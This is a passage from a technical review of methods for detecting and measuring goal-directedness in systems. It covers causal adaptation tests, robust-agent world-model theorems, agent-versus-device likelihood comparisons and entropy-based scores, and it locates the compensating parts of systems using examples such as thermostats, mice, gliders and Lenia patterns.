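The firm changes its price only if it finds out that its customers have changed. A failure to adapt may therefore mean that the system isn't an agent, or just that it hasn't found out about the change. Telling people about a change is usually easy, but an animal has to learn about it from experience.

A cautious learner can at first look like something that doesn't adapt at all, such as a rock. Suppose a mouse sees where the cheese was after every round and knows that q is either 0.9 or 0.1. It starts out 99 per cent sure that q is 0.9, which is odds of 99 to 1. Each time the cheese is on the left, those odds fall by a factor of nine, to 11 to 1 after one round and about 1.2 to 1 after two. Going left becomes the better choice only after a third such round in a row, so an experimenter who stopped after two would have recorded no adaptation.

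*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) provides a general method for planning when the change is unknown. The planner keeps joint beliefs about the current state and which change has occurred. The paper shows that this preserves the mathematical structure that standard planning methods need. The experimenter therefore doesn't have to announce the change, as long as the system can observe its effects. But if a system hasn't adapted, the experimenter can't prove by waiting longer that it never will.

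### Choosing the variables first

The procedure finds links between variables the experimenter has already chosen, so the choice of variables affects which one counts as the decision and which as the goal. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If the experimenter leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision and a correct reading is still the goal. If the experimenter leaves out the reading instead, the thermometer becomes the goal. None of these descriptions is unreasonable.

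The number of agents the test finds can also depend on the choice of variables. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a component called the critic estimates the reward for each action, and another called the actor uses those estimates to choose actions. The test finds two agents with different goals when the variables are detailed, but only one when they are coarser. In a forum reply, Kenton expected that merging variables would usually not change whether the test finds any agent, but had no results to support this.

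*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects more strongly. It gives an example with the same causal structure as the mouse example but labels no variables as mechanisms. The procedure finds an agent in the labelled version and none in the unlabelled one, although the two are essentially the same model. It also objects that some of the variables must already represent goals, and that the result is yes or no although agency seems to come in degrees.

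The complaint about labels is fair, but an experimenter can give the labels a physical meaning. In the repeated game, a mechanism is whatever stays fixed from round to round unless someone changes it, and the experimenter knows which changes were meant to last. The problem of missing goals is harder to solve. An experimenter who never thought to measure the cheese would wrongly conclude that the mouse wanted to be in a particular square.

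Some later work makes the test a matter of degree. MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and which changes to its surroundings it can cope with. They also include which changes of goal it can adapt to, which is close to Flint's retargetability. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition from *Discovering Agents* and grades systems by how they generate actions, model outcomes and adapt.

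### What a robust agent must have learned

A system that adapts to enough changes must have learned what causes what in its environment. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves this for an agent that knows what change has occurred and has to do well without retraining. The changes act on one or more variables regardless of the values of the others, for example by fixing a variable or adding a constant to it. The changes also include random mixtures of these.

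If the agent always chooses the best policy, then in almost all environments its choices are enough to work out the whole causal structure leading to its goal, including all the probabilities. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a forum post, gives the intuition that to reach a goal under many perturbations, the agent must account for how the goal's direct causes affect the goal, what affects those causes in turn, and so on back.

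An example in Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, shows how an agent's choices can reveal a probability. The agent chooses 0 or 1 and scores a point if its choice matches a variable, A. When another variable, B, is 0, A is 0 with probability 0.7, but the observer doesn't know this. The agent chooses 0 if the observer sets B to 0, and 1 if the observer sets A to 1.

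Suppose the observer sets B to 0 in a proportion w of cases and A to 1 in the rest, and the agent knows w. The probability that A is 0 is then 0.7w. The agent switches its choice when this probability equals one half, at w = 5/7. The observer finds this switching point by trying different proportions, then divides 0.5 by 5/7 to get 0.7. Using a similar procedure with B set to 1, the observer finds that A is 0 with probability 0.1. Since the two probabilities differ, B must affect A.

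Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider an agent that falls slightly short of the best possible score. The model recovered from it is approximate and may miss weak causal links. When the shortfall is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a sufficiently accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under such changes.

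The 2024 theorem doesn't apply to the mouse, because it covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't alter the environment, such as classifying pictures. Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025) extends the result to agents whose actions alter the environment. The algorithm in their earlier workshop paper must be given the decision's effects on the variables it acts on directly, which for the mouse would include the chance of slipping.

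Richens and Everitt call their result a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. The internal model principle concerns control of a particular disturbance, whereas their theorem requires good performance under a very large set of changes. The thermostat copes with the weather but not with an ice pack on its sensor, so it isn't a counterexample. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes must still have learned part of the causal structure, but haven't proved it.

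### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment the same and vary the goal instead. The agent can see the full state of the environment, and every state can be reached from every other. It is given a goal of up to n steps, or a choice between such goals, and its probability of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

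The agent's choices again reveal probabilities. For example, an observer could offer it two ways to succeed, in which a certain action must have a certain result either at most 70 times in 100 or more than 70 times. A competent agent picks the likelier one, and moving the dividing line narrows down the probability. If P is the true probability of that result, the error in the estimate is at most

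√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.75, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.065. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, has the same error limit if n is 901. Long goals can therefore compensate for poor performance. With n = 2 and δ = 0.1 the limit is about 0.65, which is too large to be useful, and for n = 1 the formula gives no limit. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned these probabilities.

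They tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, allows for randomness, and shows that the result also holds for less general agents.

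These results concern what an observer could work out from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The results also don't locate the model in any part of the agent.

Adapting to a new environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose light and warmth always change together in an animal's enclosure. The animal could learn how its actions affect both, and pursue any goal involving them, without knowing whether the lamp warms the enclosure or the warmth switches on the lamp. If someone fitted a lamp that gave off no heat, only an animal that knew which caused which could predict what would change.

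## Scoring a goal as an explanation of behaviour

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer about whether a system adapts. Another approach is to treat a proposed goal as a hypothesis and score how well it predicts the system's behaviour. This approach derives from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished the physical stance from the intentional stance. Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the intentional stance instead treats the thing as a rational agent and expects it to do whatever makes sense given the beliefs and desires they attribute to it. For Dennett, people are right to attribute a goal to something to the extent that doing so helps them predict its behaviour.

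### A goal or a list of reactions

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of the same system. One treats it as a device that follows a rule giving an output for each input, and the other as an agent that has a goal and usually picks the best action for reaching it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why its path curves as it does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the room is below the setting" and the goal "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple.

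Their third example is a network that picks moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network only reacts to the board, but a list of its reactions would be mostly seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is a short explanation. A frozen network like this is generally not an agent under the causal test, so the two approaches give different results.

Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a number. If the two descriptions start out equally probable, then

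probability of an agent = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the possible goals, and D is their probability averaged over the possible rules. A description flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour gains little from fitting this one, because it spreads its probability over so many possibilities.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a simulated maze with four balloons, each a different colour. A device could react only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it, which still allowed about 280 trillion rules. An agent had one of four goals, one for each balloon, and made mistakes at an unknown rate.

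| Path through the maze | Favoured description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps round in circles | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| to a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | agent | nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The last row shows a weakness of the method, which has to favour one description even when both are poor. Treating each random step as a roll of a fair four-sided die would have predicted the steps about 20 times as well as the device description did.

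The result also depends on which goals the calculation allows. On one path, the system headed for one balloon, changed course before reaching it and went to another. When the calculation allowed only a single fixed goal, the odds were about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device. When it allowed the goal to change, they were about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent.

For a fully general version, Orseau and colleagues consider every rule that a computer program can express, and halve a rule's weight for each extra bit in its description. They point out that a program can contain a general planner together with a goal, so anyone can rewrite an agent as a device by adding a fixed number of bits to its description. The odds in favour of an agent can then never exceed a fixed limit, however long the observation lasts. They suggest, as one remedy, penalising slow programs as well as long ones.

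### Beliefs inside a machine

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that a machine's inner workings are already known, and set out when an observer can consistently interpret its states as beliefs that serve a goal. They don't compare predictions. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a problem in which an agent has to act without seeing the whole situation. The agent's actions affect a hidden state, signals give partial information about that state, and rewards depend on the state and the action.

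The observer interprets each of the machine's internal states as a belief that assigns a probability to each hidden state. This interpretation must meet two conditions. After any signal the observer's model allows, the machine's new state must represent the belief given by Bayes' rule. The machine's output must also always be the best action given its belief.

In Biehl and Virgo's example, the machine stores a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the hidden state is 1 and not 2. Suppose the number is 0.5. According to the model, the next hidden state is 1 with probability 0.45. A certain signal then arrives with probability 0.9 if the state is 1 and 0.4 if it is 2. After that signal, the probability of state 1 should be

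0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

and the machine's rule does change its number from 0.5 to 0.648.

A simpler machine, such as a toy car with two internal states, shows how much freedom the observer still has. A flash on the left puts the car in state L, in which it steers left, and a flash on the right puts it in state R, in which it steers right. Two interpretations of state L meet the conditions. It could stand for certainty that a charging station is on the left, if the flashes always show where the station is and the car's goal is to reach it, or for certainty that there is a hole on the right, if the goal is to avoid the hole.

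Not every interpretation does. Suppose the station never moves and each flash comes from its side only nine times in ten. If the odds start even, one flash on the left makes them 9 to 1 that the station is on the left, and a second flash on the left makes them 81 to 1. But the car is in state L after each flash, and one state can't represent two degrees of belief.

Biehl and Virgo stress that a consistent interpretation need not be correct. The toy car would have the same two interpretations in a room with no station to reach and no hole to avoid. Their conditions therefore concern what a machine's states could mean, and don't establish whether the machine causes any outcome.

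### Goal-directedness in bits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The calculation starts with a set of decisions and a utility function, which gives a number for how good each outcome is. For every level of success from the worst possible to the best, it takes the most random policy that achieves that level on average. This choice avoids assuming anything about the behaviour except how successful it is. The score is how well the best-fitting of these policies predicts the actual decisions, minus how well a random guess would.

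With only two options, each policy in the set amounts to a single number, q, the probability of taking the better option. If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score in bits is the highest value of

1 + 0.8 log₂ q + 0.2 log₂(1 − q)

The 1 is the log loss, in bits, of a random guess between two options. The value is highest at q = 0.8, where it is 1 − 0.26 − 0.46 = 0.28.

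| How often the system takes the better option | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| always | 1 |
| 80 per cent of the time | 0.28 |
| half the time | 0 |
| 20 per cent of the time | 0.28 |
| never | 1 |

A system that reliably brings about the worst outcome therefore scores as highly as one that reliably brings about the best. The thermostat with the rewired heater would score highly on the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C, although it makes a cold room colder. The paper suggests making the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance, which would fix this.

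For longer tasks, each policy in the set chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is roughly the utility expected after that action and β is how strongly the policy favours better actions. If cheese has a utility of +1 and no cheese has −1, a β of 0.69 gives the two options weights of 2 and ½, so the policy chooses the better one with probability 0.8.

Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and no system can score above zero for an outcome it cannot influence. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, so a system that makes ten two-way decisions can score up to 10 bits. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one.

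That evidence is easy to overstate in a small sample. If a mouse goes towards the cheese 20 times out of 25, the total is 25 × 0.28, or about 7 bits, which means odds of about 124 to 1 against random choice. But this uses the value of q that fits best in hindsight. Averaging over all possible values of q, as Orseau and colleagues do with mistakes, gives odds of only about 24 to 1. A coin tossed 25 times can't land heads exactly half the time, so even a coin would score slightly above zero. In small samples, the estimate from recorded behaviour must therefore tend to be too high, although the paper calls it unbiased.

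### Walking past a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in one top corner and heads for the other while avoiding a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes it one square further up than it intended. They enlarged the goal region from one square to four, worked out the best policy for each size, and scored that policy in two ways. One score was for the actual reward, and the other was the highest that a search could find for any reward that depends on the agent's position. The scores use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.

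| Squares in the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Highest score found for any reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly falls as the goal region grows, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour also fits the narrower goal of reaching only those squares. The search should have found a score of at least 37.8 in the first row but did not, and the paper warns that the search guarantees only a lower bound.

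In another experiment, the agent made some moves at random. When one move in ten was random, the score for the actual reward was only 2.4, although the highest score found for any reward was still 26.1. This is probably because serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones in all the policies used for comparison, whereas this agent's random moves were just as common beside the cliff as anywhere else. The score therefore depends on both the kind and the number of mistakes a system makes. An animal with a clear goal might score very low if its attention occasionally lapsed.

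### Success by accident

A system that succeeds by accident, like the rock that happens to fit the pipe, can still get a high score. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and a mouse always turns right. The mouse scores the full 1 bit per choice, whether it is seeking the cheese or just has a habit of turning right. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on either side at random, a mouse with the habit finds it half the time and its score falls to 0, while a mouse that seeks the cheese still scores 1.

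More trials with the cheese on the right don't help to distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose that under either one the mouse makes a mistake one time in ten. Both then predict a right turn with probability 0.9, so even a thousand such trials leave the odds unchanged. Once the cheese is on the left, each left turn is nine times as likely if the mouse is after the cheese as if it has a habit of turning right. Three left turns in a row therefore multiply the odds in favour of the cheese hypothesis by 729.

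MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score reflects only the situations in which the system was observed. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. The researchers expect that scoring behaviour under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave that to future work. Even without such interventions, calculating the score requires more than recordings of behaviour, because one also has to know what other actions would have led to. The researchers' methods require running other policies in the same environment.

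In CliffWorld, an experimenter could use interference to tell the wide goal from the narrow one. If the experimenter put the agent beside one of the further goal squares, an agent with the wide goal would step onto it, while an agent with the narrow goal would walk away.

### Many goals for one behaviour

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer a system's reward function, or goal, from its behaviour. The same behaviour always fits many reward functions. For example, a function that gives the same reward for everything makes all behaviour equally good.

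*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates two reasons why several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Some are the same goal expressed in different numbers, an ambiguity the paper treats as superficial. Others are different goals that lead to the same behaviour in one environment, and observing the system in several environments can distinguish them. The paper's method picks each new environment to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the precision required. Similarly, if eight goals fit a mouse's behaviour and each trial rules out half of those left, three trials are enough to identify the goal, provided the mouse makes no mistakes.

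This works only under strong assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists them, including that the system pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. According to the paper, they are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. They are also doubtful for mice.

The ambiguity is worse if the observer doesn't know what the system believes. A mouse that turns left when the cheese is on the right may not want cheese, or it may want cheese and believe the cheese is on the left. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), people can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they are fairly sure of its basic drives, such as feeding and mating. When both goals and beliefs are uncertain, many more combinations of the two could explain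 the same behaviour.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that every system can be interpreted as pursuing some goal as well as possible, given some beliefs. This is true even if we know how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is more than any experiment could reveal. If the system always responds in the same way to the same history, there is also an interpretation in which no other behaviour would be as good. In that interpretation, the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible.

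McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge for *Agents and Devices*, because it means having a goal can't be a special feature of some behaviours. The maze calculation avoids the problem by allowing only four goals. In the general version, a goal that specifies every action would take about as long to describe as a list of reactions, so it would have no advantage over the device description. McGregor and colleagues agree that such an interpretation would rarely be useful, though their framework has no way to rank interpretations.

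An experimenter can rule out these tailor-made goals by requiring predictions from each hypothesis before the next interference. Someone who says only that the mouse wants to do whatever it does has not predicted where it will go when the cheese moves.

### Whether the score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it. Several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

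Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are not very convincing. If there is no cheese in a maze, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. They conclude that any agent then counts as directed towards anything it cannot influence. But maximum entropy goal-directedness is zero for every policy when all policies do equally well. They reply that zero is also the highest possible score here, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. A tie at zero seems to mean only that the situation provides no evidence, and an experimenter could get some by putting cheese in the maze.

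They also looked for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, so they concluded that networks don't encode goals directly. Even if that is right, a network's goal can still be easy to find by experiment, because testing the network on examples from both tasks would probably show which one it had learned.

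Their argument about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to keep another mouse from eating it. In general, if a goal is a list of conditions, they see no reliable way to tell whether a system is directed towards that list or the same list with one more condition.

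However, an extra condition often changes what the system should do. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) uses the example of someone who wants to run the Boston Marathon. If they also want to avoid injury, they still go on practice runs but lengthen them only gradually. An experimenter can look for an interference for which the goals with and without such a condition predict different behaviour. Offering the mouse bread as well would help show whether it wants cheese in particular. Feeding it first would show whether it still wants cheese when it isn't hungry.

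No series of experiments can test every possible condition. A mouse that prefers cheddar to bread may or may not prefer one brand of cheddar to another. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that beliefs can be meaningful even when there is a limit to how precisely we can specify them, and the same is true of goals. The claim that the mouse goes to cheddar rather than bread when hungry can be true even if nobody has tested different brands.

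Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score depends on the observer's choices, including which outcomes to measure, which goals to compare and where to draw the system's boundary. MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this, noting that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the observer counts the policy's own actions as the goal, and that a system can score misleadingly low if nobody measures the outcome it pursues. Two observers can therefore give the same mouse different scores without either making a mistake. But if one predicts that the mouse will follow the cheese to the left and the other that it will keep turning right, they can't both be right. The only goals that experiments can't tell apart are those that predict the same behaviour under every possible interference, as with the Grail and its perfect copy.

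Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that the scores can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings. As an alternative, they recommend running simulations to see how a system's behaviour, including its persistence, changes under different constraints. Changing those constraints while the system is running would be a form of interference.

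## Locating the part of the world that does the compensating

The tests so far have started with someone picking out a mouse, a beaver or a thermostat as the system. People usually agree on that choice, but even in a heated room there is some doubt. The system that holds the temperature steady might be the thermostat, the thermostat and the heater together, or the whole house along with the power station that supplies it. Someone looking for goal-directed subsystems in unfamiliar matter would have even less to guide the choice.

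### Damaging and freezing parts

The most direct method is to damage one part at a time, interfere as before, and see which damage stops the compensation. *The ground of optimization* gives the example of a robot that moves a vase to a certain place. The robot still gets it there if someone shifts the vase or puts a chair in the way. If someone cuts the right wire inside the robot, the vase stays wherever they leave it, so the compensation depends on something in the robot. Smashing the vase also keeps it from getting there, but only because there is no longer a vase to move. If the robot then moves a second vase to the same place, the first one wasn't doing the compensating.

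This method finds too many parts. The heated room stops compensating if the power station fails, and a person who loses their liver stops earning money. Daniel Filan used the liver to challenge an older definition of optimization, since it seems absurd to say a liver optimizes a bank balance. Flint replies that the question of which part does the optimizing generally has no answer, just as nobody can say whether the planet or the star is "doing" the orbiting.

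Freezing a part often gives a clearer result than removing it. A frozen part still works at its usual level, but it can't change in response to anything. Suppose the air outside the heated room cools from 5 °C to 2 °C:

| Part | Room temperature if someone removes it | Room temperature if someone freezes it |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 2 °C, because the heater stays off | 17 °C, because the heater still runs 75 per cent of the time |
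| Heater | 2 °C | 17 °C, because it still gives out 1,500 watts |
| Mains supply | 2 °C | about 20 °C, because the voltage was steady anyway |
| Walls | close to 2 °C | about 20 °C, because the insulation was steady anyway |

The room needs all four parts to stay warm, but only the thermostat and the heater have to change. The choice of which property to freeze matters, because fixing the power that the mains delivers, instead of its voltage, would freeze the heater too.

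Whether the liver is part of what compensates depends on which outcome is meant. Suppose a machine replaced the liver and did its work at a steady rate. A person kept healthy by the machine could still look for new work after losing a job, so the liver isn't part of what compensates for that loss. It is part of what compensates for a fall in blood sugar, because it releases more sugar when the level drops, which the machine would not do.

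Testing one part at a time can also miss parts that have a backup. In James's headless frog, losing the right foot didn't end the wiping, because the left foot took over. If a room has two heaters, each with its own thermostat and enough power for the whole room, disabling either one leaves the room warm, so neither heater seems to matter. The remedy is to damage parts in pairs or larger groups, but even 20 parts make 190 pairs to test.

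Damage can distinguish a tree from a stone lying beside it, but it doesn't single out a smaller part that makes the rest grow, because a tree has backups almost everywhere. This includes its DNA, which might seem to control the tree because it stays the same throughout the tree's life and tiny changes to it can disable the tree. Each cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies hardly affects growth. Flint adds that DNA can't do anything without the cell's machinery for making proteins and the rest of the tree to collect water and energy. The freezing test doesn't single out the DNA sequence either, because the sequence is already constant. Something else must change when the tree replaces a lost branch, possibly including the activity of the genes.

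### Where the lost information goes

Another approach looks for a boundary inside which many starting states lead to the same end. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, describes this as a fall in entropy, which here means uncertainty about a system's state. For example, if a vase may start on any of eight shelves, it takes three bits to specify which one. Once a robot has put the vase on the table, the uncertainty about its position is zero.

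The fundamental laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of the whole world can never turn into the same state. If the vase ends up on the table whichever shelf it came from, some trace of which shelf it was must remain elsewhere, perhaps in the robot's memory or in the heat its motors gave off. Samengo concludes that a goal-directed system must pass information about its starting state to something outside its boundary.

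Samengo's main illustration is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being who controls a small door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules through from right to left but not from left to right, until all the gas is on the left. Each molecule could have started in either chamber, so a gas of 100 molecules loses 100 bits of entropy. The demon has to record where each molecule came from. Storing these records need not take energy if the demon's memory starts blank, but erasing them does. To keep working, the demon therefore needs a supply of blank memory or energy, and somewhere to dump the waste. Samengo calls this metabolism in a broad sense, even in things that aren't alive.

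If an observer draws the boundary around the gas alone, entropy falls and the gas appears to have the goal of contracting into the left chamber. The entropy stays the same and the apparent goal disappears when the boundary also includes the demon and its memory. In Samengo's view, observers choose boundaries that make prediction easier. If the demon operates only on weekdays, attributing this goal to the gas gives wrong predictions on weekends, so the observer needs a more detailed description that distinguishes weekdays from weekends.

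Samengo also argues that any subsystem whose entropy falls can be said to have a goal. This criterion is too broad for this report. A hot stone in a stream cools to the temperature of the water however hot it was at first, and its entropy falls as it cools. At most, this shows that the stone returns to a state, which is the weakest of the three claims distinguished at the start.

The boundary also falls in the wrong place for finding what does the compensating. The entropy of the gas falls, but the compensation depends on the demon, because the gas spreads out again if someone wedges the door open. Likewise, the compensation for the vase depends on the robot. A fall in entropy can help identify what a system regulates, but finding the regulator still requires damaging or freezing parts of the system.

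### Gliders in the Game of Life

Some patterns persist while the parts that make them up change. Mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, an "on" cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an "off" cell turns on if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that changes shape at each step and reappears one cell further along the diagonal after four steps. It soon occupies entirely different cells, so nobody could track it by labelling the cells it started with.

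Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, argues that a glider includes both its five "on" cells and the "off" cells touching them, which form its boundary. He includes the "off" cells because the next shape won't form unless they are off. Beer follows the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described a living thing as a network of processes that keeps producing the same network.

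The 24 cells just outside this boundary have 16,777,216 possible combinations of on and off. Beer tried them all on each of the glider's two basic shapes, the wedge and the rocket. After one step, 99.57 per cent of the combinations had destroyed the wedge and 99.87 per cent had destroyed the rocket.

The wedge survived 72,440 combinations. In 8,320 of these it did just what it would have done on an empty grid. In 21,112 it changed shape or orientation in an unusual way but kept its direction of travel, and in the other 43,008 it reversed. When Beer let the surrounding cells go on following the rule, only 4,458 of the survivors were still gliders after two steps and 2,241 after ten, or about one in 7,500 of all the combinations.

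These results show how little a glider tolerates, but the survey could not have detected recovery. Beer counted a glider as destroyed if the next step didn't contain one in the right place. A pattern that broke up and re-formed three steps later would have counted as one death and one new glider. Whether something counts as recovering therefore depends partly on how long it can lose its form and still be considered the same thing.

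Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, find the boundary by tracing which processes depend on which. A process here is a cell turning on, turning off or staying as it is because of the cells around it. The network for a glider has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes have links leading in but none leading out. These produce waste that the glider leaves behind and are not part of the loop that maintains it.

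This criterion gives a sensible result for the heated room. The air in the room belongs inside the boundary, because its temperature affects the thermostat and the heater affects its temperature. The weather belongs outside, because it affects the room but the room has no noticeable effect on it. However, Beer and colleagues found that the cells a glider's survival depends on differ from one transition to the next and include some in its surroundings, so no fixed list of cells can serve as the boundary.

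### Lenia patterns and hidden regions

The Lenia patterns that Cool and colleagues studied have no fixed edge either. To decide whether a pattern was still the same one, the researchers compared the whole grid with the pattern's typical form. They listed the values of all the active cells from highest to lowest, did the same for the typical form, and averaged the differences:

distance = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m

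Here a₁ is the highest value on the grid, b₁ is the highest in the typical form, and m is the length of the lists after adding zeros to the shorter one if necessary. For example, if the values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the grid and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 in the typical form, the distance is (0.1 + 0 + 0.2)/3 = 0.1.

This measure needs no boundary because it uses every active cell on the grid. However, it ignores how the cells are arranged, so scattering a pattern's cells across the grid would not change the distance. The researchers report that it still reliably separated intact patterns from empty grids, uncontrolled growth and changes into other patterns. It works only with one pattern on the grid, because two healthy patterns would have twice as many active cells as the typical form.

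In their main experiment, Cool and colleagues hid regions of the grid from the updating rule. A Lenia cell normally changes according to a weighted average of the cells around it. When some of those cells are hidden, the rule leaves them out and scales up the remaining weights. Suppose three neighbours have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9. The average is 0.44, but with the third neighbour hidden it is

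(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2) / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.325

This is the same as assuming that a hidden cell has the average value of the visible ones.

With four patterns, ten layouts and 360 starting directions, there were 14,400 runs of up to 2,000 steps each, all starting from the centre. The patterns go by the codes O2u, K4s, K6s and S1s, and they behaved differently:

- O2u travelled straight until hidden cells came within range of its active cells, then turned away, more sharply as it got closer. It did best when it approached at an angle and worse when it met a region head-on. On average it survived longest.
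- K4s often followed the edge of a region and then shot off in a new direction. In some head-on encounters it collapsed into a pulsing shape, then re-formed and travelled back the way it had come.
- K6s also followed edges, and it could last a long time with much of its surroundings hidden.
- S1s, the pattern that usually died, rarely lived long enough to leave a useful track.

The patterns could react before they touched a region because each cell responds to others some distance away. In tests with nine-cell blocks, a block on one side of the pattern generally turned it toward the other side. Large turns came only with long, distorted recoveries, but many such recoveries left the pattern on nearly its original course.

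Cool and colleagues identify two conditions for turning away. A pattern must be able to change direction while remaining the same pattern, and a disturbance must tend to produce such a change. S1s meets the first condition but hardly the second. Damage along most of its front is also fatal, so it seldom survives to turn.

The researchers call the behaviour agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown, and suggest that the patterns change direction to preserve their form. The experiment shows clearly that three of the patterns often keep or recover their form after interference, but it gives much weaker evidence that they turn in order to do so. K4s can reverse completely, yet they survived less well on average than K6s, whose turns were comparatively weak. One might expect the opposite if turning kept the patterns alive. However, the comparison is inconclusive because it covers only four patterns,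 which differ in many other ways.

It is also doubtful that the patterns avoid a lack of information as such. Hiding a region changes the averages that nearby cells use, which changes how those cells grow. This may turn the patterns in the same sense that glass bends a beam of light entering at an angle, without the light avoiding anything. One control would be to fill the same regions with random values that the cells could read but that contained no useful information. If the patterns turned away just as strongly, missing information would not be the explanation.

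The nine-cell tests are a form of the damage method, which gives much the same result for these patterns as for the tree. The tests show where damage is fatal but don't reveal a separate part that repairs the rest. For O2u, damage is fatal in a thin strip at the centre of the front, which widens towards the core.

### Markov blankets

Some researchers hope to find boundaries from statistics alone, using Markov blankets. The Markov blanket of a set of variables is a second set such that anyone who knows its state learns nothing more about the first set from any other variable. In the heated room, the temperature at the thermostat's sensor is part of such a blanket. Cold weather affects the switch only by cooling the sensor, so someone with a full record of the sensor's temperature can predict the switch just as well without a weather report.

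Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, divides an agent's blanket into sensory states, through which the world affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the world. According to the theory, an agent acts to make its observations match what it strongly expects. For instance, people expect to be well hydrated, so they drink.

But a rock has a Markov blanket too, because the weather affects the temperature at its centre only through its outer layers. Wherever influences pass only between neighbours, every region has a blanket. In the Game of Life, the ring of cells just outside any square on the grid screens the inside from all the cells beyond. The "off" cells around a glider screen it in this way, and so do the cells around an empty patch.

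A goal-directed subsystem might still need a Markov blanket, but having one can't distinguish it from other subsystems. A rock and a person respond differently to a hammer blow, since a broken rock stays broken while a bruise heals, but someone has to strike them to find that out.

### Scrambling what a system knows

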